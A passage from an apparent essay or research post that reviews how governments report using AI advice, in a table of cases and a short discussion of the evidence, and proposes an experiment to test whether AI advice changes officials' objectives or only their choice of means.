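| Kendall and Narayan | Nothing for official business | Neither | The government's reply to an information request |
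| UK water review | Sorted public responses | Could affect either | The government's figures |
| US transport rules | Would draft supporting text | Plan | A department lawyer's description, reported in the press |

None of these cases shows an AI system originating a top-level public goal. But most of the evidence is self-reported, and governments have reasons to play down AI's role. In an August 2025 survey that Stokel-Walker cites, only 29% of Britons trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly. After Lee's post, the opposition politician Lee Jun-seok asked why Koreans shouldn't "just replace the president with Gemini". A leader who had taken a goal from a chatbot might well keep quiet about it to avoid the same ridicule.

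These cases also don't show whether advice changed any official's objectives, because nobody compared what the officials wanted before and after getting it. The experiments on moral advice and persuasion are only indirect evidence, since officials have expertise, colleagues and legal duties that the participants mostly lacked.

An experiment with officials would need to measure their objectives separately from their choice of means. For example, water officials could rank clean rivers, low bills and reliable supply by importance, and then choose among fines, inspections and subsidies for water companies. Researchers would randomly assign each official AI advice arguing for either clean rivers or low bills as the top priority, and then ask both questions again. An official who switched from fines to subsidies might have decided that subsidies would clean the rivers faster, or she might have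 started to care more about bills. The policy choice would be the same in either case, but her ranking could show whether her objectives had changed.
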